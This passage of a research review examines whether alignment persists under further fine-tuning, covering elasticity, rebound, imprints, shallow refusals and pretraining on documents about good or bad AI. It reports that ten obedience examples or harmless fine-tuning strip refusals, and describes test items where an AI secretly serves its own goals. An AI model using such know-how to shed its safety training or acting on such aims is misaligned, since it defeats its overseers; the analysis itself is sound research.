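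More recent work has measured how much knowledge survives further training. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them, then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of the new training, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To test whether the facts were gone, the researchers briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Even when they did this at the end of the second task, it scored about 96%. The retraining did not include the tested facts, so the model must have kept them.

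Fine-tuning had a similar effect on safety. Ten examples that taught a Llama chat model to be absolutely obedient cut its score on a test of harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%.

Sometimes a model recovers old knowledge without being trained on it again. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model OLMo 2 1B on facts about invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities. The model's recall of facts it already knew collapsed when it had learned almost none of the new ones. Recall of the old facts then recovered as training continued on the new facts alone, and later declined slowly.

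Palit and colleagues attribute the collapse to a shift shared by all the model's internal representations. Early in training, the quickest way to reduce errors is to push every representation towards the new set of answers. The network keeps the size of each representation fixed, so a large shared shift shrinks the details that distinguish one fact from another. Once the model has to tell the new facts apart, the shift becomes a hindrance, and training reverses it. When the new facts were about real products, whose type hints at their manufacturer, the shift remained useful and recall of the old facts never recovered. Even then, the researchers restored most of the old facts by removing a single direction from each weight update. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

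Abilities that fine-tuning suppresses can eventually be lost. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, taught small models an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models quickly stopped producing text that used the other rules. They could still interpret those rules in a passage and predict what came next, and they lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

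The suppression of a behaviour and the erasure of the underlying ability depend differently on the learning rate η. In t steps, a weight moves a distance of about η · t if every update pushes it the same way, but only about η · √t if the updates point in random directions. Covering a distance d therefore takes about d/η steps in the first case and (d/η)² in the second. If suppression comes from consistent updates and erasure from random ones, cutting the learning rate tenfold should make suppression take ten times as many steps and erasure a hundred times as many. Experiments at three learning rates fitted this pattern, which suggests that training suppresses the behaviour directly but erases the ability through accumulated noise. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original weights could prevent the erasure.

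Luo and colleagues saw the same sequence in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. Well before step 100, the model stopped writing French, but its representations of French began to deteriorate only after that. It recovered French immediately if French returned to the training data before this deterioration began, but relearned it much less well if French returned later. In larger models trained to write code, they found a similar separation only in some cases.

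### Surviving abilities and surviving aims

The bilingual model's tendency to write in French faded before its ability to read French. For a while, it hardly ever wrote French but could still use a French passage to predict the English that followed. Which language to write in is the closest thing to a choice in that experiment, so the survival of early abilities does not necessarily mean that early values also survive underneath what people teach later.

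Good behaviour often requires an ability that could be misused. A model must recognise a dangerous request before it can refuse it, and a robot arm that slows down near hands still needs to move fast when nobody is there. The arm can therefore keep its ability to rush even if gentleness has completely replaced its old habit near people.

Fast relearning also has two possible explanations. If a few minutes of speed training make the arm rush past hands again, the old aim may have survived, or the arm may have learned a new aim quickly because it already knew how to move fast. Engineers could distinguish between these explanations by giving the same training to a second arm with equal skills that had never rushed past anyone. If the first arm changed sooner, it had probably kept more than the skill. The result with ten refusals needs the same comparison before it can count as evidence that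 a human-derived preference survived, because a model that had never learned to refuse might also learn to do so from ten examples.

Reversion, the return of an old habit without retraining, would be stronger evidence. Palit and colleagues saw old facts return this way, but facts differ from aims, and testing whether pretraining behaviour returns in aligned models requires different experiments.

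## Whether fine-tuned behaviour reverts to pretraining behaviour

A language model sometimes recovered forgotten facts while training only on new ones. If values can return too, alignment may be a temporary layer over what a model learned in pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is. Ji, Wang and colleagues call the underlying property *elasticity* and divide it into *resistance*, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and *rebound*, a quick return to that behaviour when later training goes against the alignment. They attribute both to the size of the pretraining corpus. Later experiments confirm that fine-tuned behaviour often reverses quickly, but give little support to this explanation.

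### Alignment as a weak spring

The argument starts from the fact that predicting text and compressing it are the same problem. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a compression program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a tree of yes-or-no choices and assume that a model of limited size learns the tree only down to a certain depth. When the model learns from several datasets, its probability at each branch is the average of the datasets' probabilities, weighted by dataset size.

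Their theorem concerns pretraining data of size n₁, alignment data of size n₂ and a small amount of further data of size n₃. Let k = n₁/n₂ and l = n₃/n₂, and let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses the pretraining and alignment data. If k is very large and l is very small, then

dγ₂/dl = Θ( k · dγ₁/dl ),

where Θ means that the two sides stay within a constant factor of each other. In words, further data changes the model's fit to the alignment data about k times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The product of size and change is therefore roughly the same for both:

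n₁ · Δ₁ ≈ n₂ · Δ₂,

where Δ is the change in the KL divergence between the model and each dataset. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the weaker spring stretches further.

Suppose a model has 10¹² tokens of pretraining data and 10⁸ tokens of alignment data, so k, the ratio between them, is 10,000. If further training shifts the model's fit to the pretraining data by 0.00001 bits per token, its fit to the alignment data shifts by about 0.1 bits per token. Multiplying each shift by the size of its dataset gives about 10⁷ bits in both cases.

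### A mixture is not a sequence

The theorem assumes that the model learns from all three datasets as one mixture, but real models learn from them one after another, which makes a large difference.

Suppose the pretraining data contains 10,000 times as many dangerous requests as the alignment data, and that 10% of the replies to these requests are refusals in the pretraining data, compared with 100% in the alignment data. A model trained on both datasets mixed together would refuse with probability (10,000 · 0.1 + 1) / 10,001, or about 10.01%. It would never have become aligned, so its low refusal rate would not be a reversion to pretraining behaviour. A model that trains on the alignment data last can learn to refuse almost every time.

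The predicted effect is also far too small. According to the formulas in the proof, the fit to the alignment data shifts by roughly a constant times n₃/n₁. With a million tokens of further training, n₃/n₁ is one millionth, so the change would be too small to notice. More pretraining data would make it even smaller, but in the same paper's experiments, models with more pretraining reverted faster.

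Ji and colleagues also misinterpret the sign of their result. They define γ as a constant minus the length of the compressed text, so a larger γ means better compression. They prove that γ₂ rises as further data arrives, but interpret the rise as a loss of alignment. By their definition, the further data slightly improves the fit to the alignment data, because it makes pretraining less dominant.

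When a model is pretrained and then fine-tuned, the amount of pretraining can affect the result only through the weights it produces. The theorem doesn't describe this effect, so the case for elasticity depends on the experiments, which did train models in sequence.

### Resistance and rebound in experiments

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned base models on a dataset in three equal parts and saved a checkpoint after each part. They collected each checkpoint's answers to new prompts, then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers (forward alignment) and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers (inverse alignment). For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, the training loss between the first two checkpoints was 0.1589 for inverse alignment and 0.2018 for forward alignment. Inverse alignment had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons across three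 models and three datasets, though the gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0961.

This evidence is weaker than its consistency suggests, because the two directions use different target texts. The earlier checkpoints' answers may simply have been more predictable, which would allow a lower loss. If a checkpoint chooses between two phrasings with equal probability, no model can get the average loss on that choice below ln 2, or about 0.69, whereas the loss can fall to zero if the checkpoint always uses the same phrasing. Every checkpoint had also already begun fine-tuning, so none of the comparisons involved a return to the pretrained model itself.

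To test whether models rebound towards their pretrained behaviour, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of its opposite. The desired behaviour was continuing film reviews in a positive tone in one task and replying safely in conversation in the other. Models trained on more examples of the desired behaviour scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster once the opposite training began and ended up lower. The decline then slowed and levelled off. Ji and colleagues interpret the fast phase as rebound and the slow phase as resistance, because by then the model is close to its pretrained behaviour.

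The spring law doesn't predict this result, since a larger alignment dataset should act as a stiffer spring and change less. Ji and colleagues argue instead that the pull back towards pretrained behaviour is stronger when a model is further from it. The scores could also have fallen faster partly because high scores have further to drop, but that wouldn't explain why the better-trained models ended up lower.

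The fall was faster at first and slower afterwards in larger Qwen models (comparing 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights). The same was true of later checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, as its pretraining grew from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. On film reviews, the researchers found similar patterns with checkpoints from 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens and when they used DPO for the negative stage. They also saw rebound in a model with 72 billion weights. But larger or better-pretrained models may just learn the negative examples faster. When the researchers taught negative reviews first and positive ones second, larger models again changed faster, which fits both explanations.

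In all of these experiments, the second stage taught the opposite behaviour. The results therefore show that recent training can quickly overturn earlier fine-tuning, but they can't establish that the models reverted to their pretraining behaviour.

### A pull away from the current behaviour

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, analyse what each step of supervised fine-tuning does to a model that has already learned a behaviour. Every step raises the probability of the training text and lowers the probability of what the model would otherwise have written. In the simplest case, with one-word replies and no interaction between words, the change in the probability S of an aligned reply is proportional to

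S · (1 − S) · [ D − S · c₊ + (1 − S) · c₋ ].

D, the *driving force*, is positive if the new training text resembles the model's aligned replies more than its other replies. The remaining two terms form the *rebound force*. c₊ is the sum of the squared probabilities of the aligned replies, given that the reply is aligned, and measures how concentrated those replies are. c₋ is the same measure for the other replies.

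Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests, always with the same word, and otherwise chooses evenly among ten other replies. Then c₊ is 1, c₋ is 0.1, and the rebound force is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If the model chooses evenly among ten different refusals, c₊ falls to 0.1 and the force is only −0.08. New text that contains none of these replies has a D of zero, so it would weaken the single stock refusal much faster than the ten varied ones.

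This formula has no term for pretraining. If c₊ and c₋ are equal, the rebound force pushes S towards 50%, regardless of how the base model behaved. It acts against whichever behaviour currently dominates, so bad behaviour should be as unstable as good behaviour.

Huang and colleagues gave two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, general instruction training, then trained them to give safe replies, and then unsafe ones. Safety quickly returned to its starting level, however long the safe stage had lasted. When they taught models to give harmful advice first, a few steps of training on good advice removed most of the bad behaviour.

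They also varied the refusals across four datasets. One used a single sentence throughout, another used ten stock sentences, a third used refusals written by a language model, and a fourth rewrote those in ten styles. Models that learned from more varied refusals became safer, and they lost their safety more slowly even when the next stage contained only ordinary instructions. Training on ordinary instructions comes closest to a true test of reversion, because it doesn't directly encourage or discourage refusing. It wasn't entirely neutral, though, because the instructions came from Alpaca, which teaches a model to do what the user asks, and the researchers had already used the same dataset to prepare the models.

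Huang and colleagues say their results are consistent with the theory. They do not claim to have measured the two forces, which they could not compute for models of this size. The theory also assumes supervised fine-tuning on limited data, so it may not hold for long post-training or reinforcement learning.

### What reversal leaves behind

If a model returned to its pretrained state, its earlier alignment would leave no trace. To look for such a trace, Huang and colleagues stopped the reverse training when a model's safety score was within half a percentage point of its starting value. They then measured the probability the model gave to the safe replies from the first stage.

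| Steps of safe training before the reversal | Average log-probability per token of the safe replies |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | −1.376 |
| 128 | −1.152 |
| 256 | −1.103 |
| 512 | −1.064 |
| 1,024 | −1.041 |

These figures are for one run of Gemma-2-2B, and two other runs gave nearly the same values. After 1,024 steps of safe training, the model's behaviour had completely reversed, but it still gave each token of the old replies about 1.4 times its original probability (e^(1.376 − 1.041) ≈ 1.40). Positive and negative film reviews left similar traces, and harmful advice left a noisier one.

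The researchers call this trace an *imprint*, and it also affected later learning. When they trained the models on the first stage's data again, those that had received more of the original training relearned the behaviour faster, although all of them started from the same score. The same happened with harmful advice, so a model whose bad training appears to have been undone may pick up the bad behaviour more easily than one that never had that training.

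A tendency to revert to pretraining behaviour can't explain why the trace grows with the length of the earlier training. But the log-probabilities alone don't prove that a preference persisted. The safe and unsafe replies answered the same kinds of request, so training on either would make a model more familiar with this kind of text. A model that went through only the unsafe stage would be a better baseline than the base model.

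A learned preference can stop controlling a model's behaviour but still leave an imprint in the network, much as facts and abilities can remain hidden there after the model seems to have forgotten them. Engineers who check only the model's behaviour could therefore wrongly conclude that they had restored its original state.

### Further training on ordinary data

Fine-tuning an aligned model on harmless tasks, as developers often do, is a fairer test of reversion than training it on the opposite behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) directly measured whether such training moves a model towards its pretrained version. The researchers fine-tuned aligned Llama and Qwen models on 3,000 ordinary instruction examples, chosen by how much each would change the model's weights.

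Training the Llama model on examples that called for the largest changes left it closer to its pretrained version and further from its aligned version than training it on examples that called for moderate changes. Its KL divergence from the pretrained version was 0.51 after the largest-change examples and 0.68 after the moderate ones. Its divergence from the aligned version was 0.14 and 0.06, respectively. Qwen showed the same pattern. Llama's rate of harmful replies rose from 3.2% to 9.8% after training on a random selection, but only to 4.9% after training on the moderate examples.

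This is some of the better evidence for a pull towards pretraining, but the pull depends on what the new examples require as well as how many there are. Many of the examples that required large changes had very short answers, while the aligned models tended to write long ones, so some of the movement towards the pretrained model may reflect a change in style. Bach and colleagues also compared the direction of each example's update with the direction from the aligned weights back to the pretrained ones. Updates from examples that required large changes matched that direction slightly better in parts of the final layer, but not in the middle layers. The researchers regard this as preliminary.

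*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares 121 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma3-12B-it with the models they started from. Fine-tuning often changed how aligned a model was, but some versions became less aligned and others more, and in many categories the variation between versions was larger than the average change. Differences in training data could hide a weak tendency to revert to pretraining behaviour, but a strong one should have been visible.

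After post-training, models in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Their misalignment stayed near its level at the end of post-training and didn't return to its level at the end of pretraining.

### Decisions that are hard to change

Some existing behaviour is hard for developers to change. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) asked two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whether a platform should remove or allow various health claims and social media posts. The models first decided without any policy. The researchers then told them to be more permissive or more restrictive, and counted how many of the relevant decisions changed.

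Under the permissive policies, 51% to 80% of removals became approvals. Under the restrictive policies, 48% to 67% of approvals became removals in three of the four cases. The exception was Llama on health claims, where only 10% changed.

These figures overstate how much the models stuck to their original decisions. The researchers counted every original approval as a conflict with the restrictive policy, including approvals of true health claims, which that policy also allows. Of the claims it had originally allowed, Llama removed 17% of those the dataset labels false and 16% of those that mix truth and falsehood. Mistral removed 83% and 64%. Llama did leave up most of the claims that the policy told it to remove, but it may have done so because it couldn't identify them as false, rather than because it was sticking to its earlier decisions.

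Barreto and colleagues fine-tuned both models on examples of the new policies using LoRA, but this didn't reliably help. Under all four policies, Mistral changed fewer decisions than it had with instructions alone, and Llama changed fewer under two. Some of these results have simple explanations. Several of the health datasets had only about a third of the planned examples, and in one apparent failure, Llama had largely learned the policy. Its rate of change on social media posts under the restrictive policy fell from 48% with instructions alone to 21% after fine-tuning. But it changed only 5% of its decisions on inoffensive posts, which were labelled as allowed in its training data, compared with 75% on hateful posts and 79% on offensive ones.

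Both models had already gone through post-training, so the experiment can't distinguish habits learned in pretraining from those people added later. The old behaviour that is hard to change could itself be a preference learned from people. The results do count against the idea that all alignment is fragile, because some decisions can be much harder to change than others in the same model.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

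In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that safety fine-tuning mainly changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens of its reply, which partly explains why its effects are fragile. The aligned model is much more likely than the base model to begin with an apology, but further into the reply the two make similar predictions. If a reply begins differently, the safety training has much less influence over how it continues. Qi and colleagues use "shallow" to describe where in the reply the training has its effect, but the problem is also a gap in the training data, since ordinary safety examples rarely include a reply that starts badly and then recovers.

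*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on *autoregressive consistency*, the tendency of base models to continue whatever they have started. Even a base model can predict much of a refusal after its opening words, so it has less left to learn from safety training.

When a model learns to produce a particular token, the training signal on that token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If a base model gives the first word of an apology a probability of 0.05 and a later word 0.98, the signal is 0.95 for the first word and 0.02 for the later one. Lyu and colleagues prove that when a base model predicts the later tokens almost perfectly, both supervised fine-tuning and DPO leave those predictions nearly unchanged, provided the total amount of training is small enough.

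Real models meet the first condition only loosely. Lyu and colleagues measured two Llama base models on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful reply. For both kinds of reply, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5 rather than near 1. That still leaves a substantial training signal at later positions, though much of it probably goes into choosing between equivalent wordings, which would teach the model little about whether to refuse. The theorem therefore explains why the signal is strongest at the start, but not why later changes should be negligible.

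A robot arm could have a similar weakness if people only demonstrated how to begin a careful movement. It would start slowly near a hand, then return to its old habits for the rest of the movement. Demonstrations that begin halfway through a fast pass and show how to slow down would cover the missing cases.

### A refusal signal that loses out

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, looked for the same fragility inside the network. They started with Llama and Qwen models that refused every harmful request in a standard test. After a little fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the models complied with most of these requests. Their other abilities declined less, though not trivially. In a related test, a Llama model trained on science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4% accuracy after the same kind of fine-tuning.

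The size of the safety loss varies greatly between studies. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on randomly chosen instructions, and it gave harmful replies less than 10% of the time, though their training settings and test requests were different. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA preserved most refusals at first but fewer as training increased.

To see what had changed, Guo and colleagues decoded the network's internal state after each layer, as if it were about to produce the first word of a reply. In the aligned model, the refusal signal grew through the later layers until it exceeded the compliance signal. After the harmless fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew, but the compliance signal rose earlier and ended up higher. The network apparently still detected that a refusal was relevant, but this no longer determined the reply. They describe this as a failure of *routing*,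 the step that connects what a model has detected to what it does.

The researchers then copied internal states from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the difference between the refusal and compliance signals, which is expected because that state almost completely determines the next word. Copying earlier states restored less, which is more informative. The later layers of the fine-tuned model must have undone some of the correction, and this supports the view that much of the damage is in those layers.

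Only ten safety examples were needed to restore the refusals after the smaller amount of harmless training, and fifty after a larger amount. Starting each reply with a fixed apology also reduced harmful replies, without any further training. The rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in a Llama model that had been trained on about 10,000 safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one that had been trained on 256.

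Guo and colleagues conclude that the knowledge behind the refusals survived. The apology alone is weak evidence for this, because base models also tend to continue a refusal once it has begun. The difference between the two Llama models is stronger evidence, since the one with more safety training benefited more from the same opening words. This fits the imprint that Huang and colleagues found, although the two models also started with different rates of harmful replies.

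None of this shows that the fine-tuned models returned to their pretraining behaviour. A base model doesn't reliably answer questions, whereas these models answered harmful requests in the way their new training had taught them to answer harmless ones. They may have generalised that training, which taught them to do what the user asks, to requests that their earlier safety training had taught them to refuse.

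## Experiments that put values into pretraining from the start

Most reversion experiments used only models with ordinary pretraining, so when a fine-tuned behaviour faded, researchers couldn't tell how much the pretraining contributed. They can test this more directly by training several models that differ only in the small part of their pretraining data that bears on values, giving them all the same post-training, and comparing how they behave. For the robot arm, this would mean training two arms in simulation, one with hands nearby from the start and one without, and then giving both the same afternoon of demonstrations.

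Any remaining difference must come from the early data or from chance. Chance is hard to rule out because pretraining is expensive. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours of processor time and cost roughly $35,000, so the researchers trained each version only once.

### Feedback during pretraining or after it

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of this kind. It used very small models, with 124 million weights, trained on 3.3 billion tokens of text. In place of human judgement, automatic scorers rated sentences for offensiveness or personal information, and lines of code for breaches of a style guide. The most successful method, conditional training, put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line. Users later started the model with the "good" marker, so it could learn from bad text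 without imitating it. Its average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

Korbak and colleagues also tried adding the markers late. A model that had them throughout training produced 1.3 items of personal information per 1,000 characters, compared with 1.8 for a model that had them only in the second half and 2.3 for one that had them only in the last tenth. They conclude that it is better to learn good behaviour from the start than to learn bad behaviour and then try to unlearn it. But the first model also saw twice as much marked text as the second and ten times as much as the third, so the results could reflect quantity as well as timing.

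Academic work on the idea then paused for about two years, according to the essay *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*.

### Documents about good and bad AI

Language models read a great deal about AI during pretraining, including science fiction about machines that turn on people. *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether this makes the models behave worse. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The baseline model was trained on ordinary text. For a second model, they used a keyword list to remove most text about AI, replacing 9.3% of the pretraining data. Two more models were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots. One model's documents described AI systems that behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's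 described systems that behaved well, often after considering the bad option.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly serve the AI's own. The researchers based 2,671 of the questions on articles about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered the situations in these questions. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they tested how the model acted in situations the documents didn't cover.

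Every model then went through the same SFT, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same DPO. The researchers also trained versions that saw the synthetic documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens of training afterward. These late versions saw about a tenth as much synthetic text. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. For the last two columns, the researchers told each model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

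| Synthetic documents | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions | After post-training, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| None, and text about AI removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Misaligned AI, midtraining only | 67.2 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 38.0 |
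| Misaligned AI, after midtraining | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Aligned AI, midtraining only | 6.0 | 4.3 | 13.8 | 13.3 |
| Aligned AI, after midtraining | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

Adding documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, a much larger reduction than removing text about AI produced. After identical post-training, the rate was still 9% with those documents and 34% without them. The gap was nearly as large on the textbook questions.

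However, this was a weak test of what happens when early and later training conflict. The safety examples in post-training mostly taught the models to refuse toxic or dangerous requests, while the test questions were about deception, power and survival. Because post-training included little about these subjects, the result is mainly evidence that early data can determine how models behave in situations that post-training leaves out. The early data had less lasting influence on personality tests, where post-training removed most of the differences between models in traits such as narcissism.

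One result counts against the view that early values prevail. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI throughout pretraining made misaligned choices 21% of the time after post-training, compared with 34% for the baseline. The researchers suggest that post-training can more easily target bad behaviour the model has already learned well. That can't be the whole explanation, because this model's misalignment had already dropped early in midtraining, when the proportion of bad examples in its training data was still the same. They found no clear reason for that drop. When the bad examples came only at the end, the final model made misaligned choices about 42% of the time, more than the baseline. So similar documents either helped or harmed the final model depending on when they appeared in training, unless one of these single runs was a fluke.

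Adding the good examples late also gave most of their benefit. The model trained on them only after midtraining ended up making misaligned choices on 9% of the article questions, the same rate as the model trained on them throughout. Post-training had raised the first model's rate from 1%, while the second model's rate hardly changed, so the late examples may have had a stronger but less lasting effect. Adding the examples during midtraining worked somewhat worse than either, but with one run of each, differences of a few points are hard to interpret.

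These models had shown no elasticity under further harmless training. But all four main models became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. The good examples gave no consistent protection against this.

The researchers also tried fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a kind AI companion, but it worked much less well than the documents about high-stakes decisions. They think the main reason may be that the high-stakes documents closely matched the test questions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* follows up on how widely such training carries over.

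### What a choice between two letters measures

A model that always picks the first answer, regardless of content, will score 50% on this test, because the researchers averaged over both orders. If a model did this on 60% of the questions and picked the aligned answer on the rest, it would appear misaligned 30% of the time. The baseline had the strongest position bias of all the models, which may account for some of its poor score. But position bias moves scores towards 50%, so it can't explain why the late bad examples raised them to 74%.

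The questions are also easy for a capable model. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time when prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A good score shows that a model can recognise the approved answer and will give it under that prompt. It is much weaker evidence of how the model would act in a long task with real tools, which the experiment's own models were too small to attempt.

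Post-training was also simple, with no reinforcement learning. Two released models of similar size, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B, were trained without the added documents and scored 8% and 13% with the same prompt. They are much more capable than the models in the experiment, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that good scores don't depend on special pretraining. Similarly, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that RL aimed at beneficial traits improved behaviour well beyond the subjects used in training, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. The 25-point gap in *Alignment Pretraining* might be much smaller after post-training of that kind.

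### Starting from the first token

Late insertion worked well in *Alignment Pretraining*, but starting early had a clear advantage in a later experiment. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted comments averaging 53 tokens into about 10% of the pretraining documents. Another model wrote the comments in the first person, as an assistant judging the text by a written constitution. The comments made up about 0.5% of the training text. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half benign, so that the model being trained wouldn't associate the assistant only with harmful material.

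The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. One trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another only during midtraining. Both trained on exactly the same tokens overall, which avoids the difference in data quantity in Korbak and colleagues' comparison. All the models then went through supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations written in the same assistant's voice.

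Including the comments from the first token made the model follow the constitution better, while midtraining alone had little effect. On moral dilemmas that the training did not target, the model with early comments chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the midtraining model. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, whereas the models without early comments ranked learning and creativity highest. Increasing the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60% hardly changed these results.

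Midtraining produced somewhat more resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests) than starting early did. This may explain part of the disagreement with *Alignment Pretraining*. Late training could be enough for behaviour close to the examples, such as refusing harmful requests or answering questions like those in the documents, while early training could help values carry over to unfamiliar cases. Nobody has tested this directly, and the two experiments also differ in the kind of text they added.

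The early model's advantage on the moral dilemmas appeared only if the post-training conversations resembled the comments in pretraining. Minder and colleagues call this connection *persona binding*. To test what carried over from pretraining, they removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early model still cited articles missing from post-training at 21% of its usual rate, while a model without the comments never cited them. So some of what the assistant expressed came from pretraining alone, but most of its habit of citing an article depended on later reinforcement.

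Minder and colleagues then trained the finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. All of them followed the constitution less well and chose risky options more often, but the early models still did best. Every model also became much easier to jailbreak, with success rates for one set of harmful requests rising from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Replaying 3,000 safety examples during the chemistry training brought the rate back to about 2% and reversed most of the loss in values. Early training therefore made the values more persistent but had no comparable effect on refusals. Similarly, when the researchers removed the internal signal for refusal, every model became easy to jailbreak, but the early models still did best on values.

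These measures also have limits. Small models often hedge or refuse when they write freely, so the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the available answers. After the chemistry training, the researchers had to supply the beginning of the answer because the models could no longer reliably reply with a single letter.

Starting early had a bigger advantage over midtraining for the larger model. On the moral dilemmas, the advantage was about 4 points for a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points for the larger one. Two sizes are not enough to establish a trend, and the two models were also trained on different amounts of text. Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training cannot install values that a model did not learn in pretraining, but they tested only a modest amount of SFT and no RL, which is not enough to establish this.

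Starting at the first token isn't always best, either. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They added refusals, marked harmful passages and rewrote others to explain the danger. They introduced these changes either at the start or after the first 20% or 60% of training, which used only safe text. With ordinary text generation, the later starts gave the safest models, and a start at 20% held up best after fine-tuning on mathematics. The amount of safety material can't explain this, because the models that started later saw less of it.

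Starting at the beginning worked best when Sam and colleagues used a search that discards continuations the model associates with the marker for harmful text. This search depends on the model reliably linking the marker to harmful content, and longer exposure probably strengthens that link. To explain the advantage of waiting, they suggest that a model may need to learn basic language before safety lessons can become more than crude rules, but they didn't test this.

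### Matched models that respond differently to training

Early data can also affect how a model responds to later training without changing how it behaves before that training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a model with 1 billion weights that had been trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a single source, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts. All six copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals.

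At this point the models scored within about one point of each other on refusals, following instructions and general ability. The researchers then applied DPO on general preference data. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32 percentage points in the model that had last read web pages and by 24 in the one that had last read safety text. RL on finding greatest common divisors produced the same pattern. Both models reached about 59% accuracy on the arithmetic, but the refusal rate fell by 17 points in the web-page model and by only 6 in the safety-text model.

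An engineer who tested the models after SFT would have had no reason to prefer one over the other. The hidden difference between them resembles the imprint that Huang and colleagues found after reversing a behaviour, except that it came from pretraining. The models learned to refuse from SFT, and the right pretraining made that later lesson more persistent, which is the opposite of what people usually worry early training will do.

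The safety text had to come last to have this effect. In a further test, two models trained on the same safety text and the same filtered web text in opposite orders. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, DPO lowered the refusal rate by 21 points when the safety text came second and by 36 when it came first. The content of the text also mattered. A collection of writing about norms and AI governance gave no consistent protection, even though it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text.

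The effect also shrank as the 500 million tokens of safety text became a smaller share of the model's training. Protection fell from 9 points after 49 billion tokens of earlier training to 3 points after 504 billion, and to about half a point after 4 trillion. Restoring the original proportion of 1% at 4 trillion tokens would take 40 billion tokens of safety text. The protected model was also more likely to refuse harmless requests, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' replies were. Lu and colleagues' method had mainly preserved a general readiness to refuse, rather than better judgement about when to refuse.

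### Early data that hinder later learning

If early data make later lessons harder to learn, then waiting to introduce values would carry a cost of its own. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, measure this kind of *primacy bias* as

primacy sensitivity = final loss with other data first − final loss with target data first,

where the loss is the error on the target data after a long second stage that is the same for both models.

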